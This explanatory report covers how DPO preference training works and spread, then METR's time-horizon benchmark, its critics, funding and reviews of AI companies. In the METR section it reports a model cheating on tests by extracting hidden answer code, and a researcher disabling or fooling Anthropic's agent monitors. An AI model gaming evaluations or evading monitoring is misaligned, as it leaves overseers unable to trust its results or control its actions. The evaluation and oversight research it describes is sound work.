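r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, so it cancels. The rest consists of probabilities that language models already compute, so developers can train the language model on people's choices directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer A and rejected answer B, the loss is

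loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β ln[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs.

Suppose β is 0.5, and the starting model gives A a probability of 2% and B a probability of 4%. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises A to 4% and lowers B to 2%, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. The expression inside σ is then 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.69, σ of that is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. If training had instead lowered A to 1% and raised B to 8%, the loss would have risen to 1.10. To correct that mistake, the method would give the pair twice as much weight as in the first case. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

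DPO generates no text during training and needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training simpler and more stable. But DPO and reinforcement learning have the same ideal solution only in theory. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps testing new answers from the model as it changes.

### Experiments on free models and data

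The largest model in the original experiments was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI's volunteers had trained on Google's spare chips. For the dialogue experiment, the researchers used EleutherAI's 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had published, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Stanford supplied part of the computing.

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's version to a human-written one 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the older method. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also had a higher win rate on news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on, at 36% compared with 26%. The dialogue result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not get a publicly available model trained with reinforcement learning to beat the untuned Pythia.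 They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers and found the two about equally good.

A university department could easily afford these experiments. If each reply and its conversation came to 300 tokens, one pass through Anthropic's data would take about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, including the calculations for the frozen copy. At the rate in the first worked example, that is less than two GPU-hours, or about $3. The actual cost was surely higher, since the researchers used older chips and ran many experiments.

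### Companies that used DPO

The French company Mistral used DPO for the assistant version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, seven months after the paper appeared. Meta used it in 2024 for Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-J. Meta had tried the usual reinforcement learning method too, and reported that DPO took less compute and produced a model that followed instructions better. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because Meta explained why it chose DPO over the alternative. Alibaba used DPO for Qwen 2.5, and OpenAI began offering it to customers who wanted to tune its models.

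DPO has probably become less important since then. Meta kept a short DPO stage for Llama 4 in 2025, but only after reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's account of Qwen 3 describes reinforcement learning instead of DPO. DPO suits matters of taste, such as tone, better than long tasks in which a program checks the result, and those tasks now take up much of post-training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to tell whether they still use DPO.

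DPO also makes a model safer only if its preference data favours safer responses. A company that adopts the method can train a model more cheaply on any set of preferences. Ai2 used DPO for the preference training that made Olmo more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Timing AI against people

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its best-known work measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks:

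- 66 single steps of software work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds
- 97 tasks, mostly in software, taking between a minute and 30 hours
- 7 machine-learning research problems, rated at eight hours each

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. Their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours, which would cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour. For most tasks, the researchers averaged the times of the people who succeeded, and for 21 tasks they had to estimate. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

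probability of success = σ(k × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and k controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth as long, or 22 minutes, then k is about 0.86 and the curve predicts success on 22% of eight-hour tasks.

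The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this trend than in any one model's score, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift every model's score in the same direction. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The horizon describes work that someone new to a project could do from written instructions. When METR tested this on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix problems. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although they improved on these at a similar rate.

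### When models outgrow the test

The newest models can do most of METR's original tasks, so few hard ones are left to measure them with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels any reading above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats such attempts.

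| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but because its own measurement had failed, it relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

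In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would be able to finish month-long tasks around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation.

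The update also tested judgement, where models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Outside statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon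 from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more serious objection is that the measure exaggerates what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's staff already know their own. METR found that contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers, which could explain much of it. Either way, a forecaster who reads a one-week horizon as a week of an experienced employee's work will expect too much of AI.

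### Who uses the chart

Forecasters rely heavily on the chart. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. An engineer at Google DeepMind wrote that the chart was how many people first encountered the idea that AI would matter a great deal.

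METR's chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments use, according to foxphilip in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. OpenAI and Google now publish figures on how long a task AI can complete within their own companies. They may have taken the idea of measuring AI in human hours from METR, although the unit is obvious enough that they could have chosen it themselves.

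Companies have little reason to resist this measure, since it requires almost nothing from them and a longer horizon is good publicity for a new model. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would accept a finding that hurt them.

### METR's money, staff and access

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. Later supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

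METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, as its *Why donate?* explains. These policies protect it from many of the conflicts of interest facing groups that expect money from Anthropic's founders and staff. But the donation rule applies to employees, so it may still allow gifts from outside investors who own AI shares.

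METR lists 27 technical staff and promises on its *Careers* page to pay base salaries competitive with those of top AI laboratories. At the $350,000 a year that junior researchers earn there, the technical staff would cost about $9.5 million a year. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete with the laboratories for people who understand how those laboratories train and protect their models. Paying such salaries is expensive for a charity but far cheaper than competing with the laboratories on compute.

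The companies do give METR free use of their models and, for some projects, access to models and information they keep private, which METR could not easily buy. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

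That access comes with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

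METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developers, and the other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator can test such models without permission, but cannot learn from the weights how a company uses or monitors its models internally.

### What companies changed

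The best-documented case concerns gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to behave as a malicious user might want, to find out how dangerous it could become. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine and explained why it had rejected the others, so the review almost certainly changed the tests.

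One of the four biology tests, ProtocolQA, consists of questions about errors in laboratory procedures. It mattered most in deciding whether a model was highly dangerous, because an earlier OpenAI model had already beaten experts on the other three. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI checked the test further, reran every model on a corrected version, and trained gpt-oss on more relevant data to see how high it could score.

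OpenAI did not accept everything METR asked for. METR wanted clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable of causing harm. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. It also did not adopt the one safeguard METR recommended, though METR had ranked it a low priority. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and had not asked METR whether releasing the weights was wise.

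Anthropic's experience was similar. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise its public report. But it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so the review gave the company no reason to withdraw the model.

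METR did not advise against release in either case, and it judged GPT-5.6 Sol unlikely to enable fully automated AI research. The reviews therefore do not show whether a company would hold back a profitable model because an outside group objected, only that companies will fix a test or an argument when an outsider finds a flaw in it.

METR may have had its largest effect on written safety policies. It helped develop the idea that a company should commit in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain dangerous abilities, and most major developers have since adopted such policies. The evidence for METR's influence is moderately good, since it worked on a prototype before these policies became common. But the claim comes from METR, and companies also faced pressure from governments and their own staff. A policy is also easy to publish. Each company sets its own thresholds, can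 rewrite them, and may not reveal them, as the gpt-oss review found.

### Why safeguards spread more slowly

DPO spread because it saved companies money, but a safeguard usually adds costs, which can be large if it delays a release. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 implies revenue of about $17 billion, or $186 million a day. If a two-week delay cost the company 5% of its revenue over that time, it would lose $130 million. METR's time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a company has a strong reason to release the model before the results are ready.

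Some safeguards, such as filtering training data, are cheap enough to avoid this problem. Companies also accept higher costs when a safeguard protects them directly. OpenAI pays to monitor its models' reasoning, for example, and an agent that deceives its users or breaks out of its restrictions can harm OpenAI before it harms anyone else. Outside researchers may only need to show that safeguards like these work.

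It is harder to persuade a company to accept a burden that mainly protects other people. A company that waits for an outside evaluation may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A law that applies to all of them can remove that disadvantage. Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety policies, which was previously voluntary, though companies still choose most of the content. Large customers could achieve something similar by refusing to buy models without an independent evaluation.

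METR's contract with the European AI Office may matter more than its small value suggests. METR cannot make a company share information or postpone a release, but a regulator can use METR's methods to decide what companies must measure. The regulator would still need staff who can tell when a model has cheated on the test.
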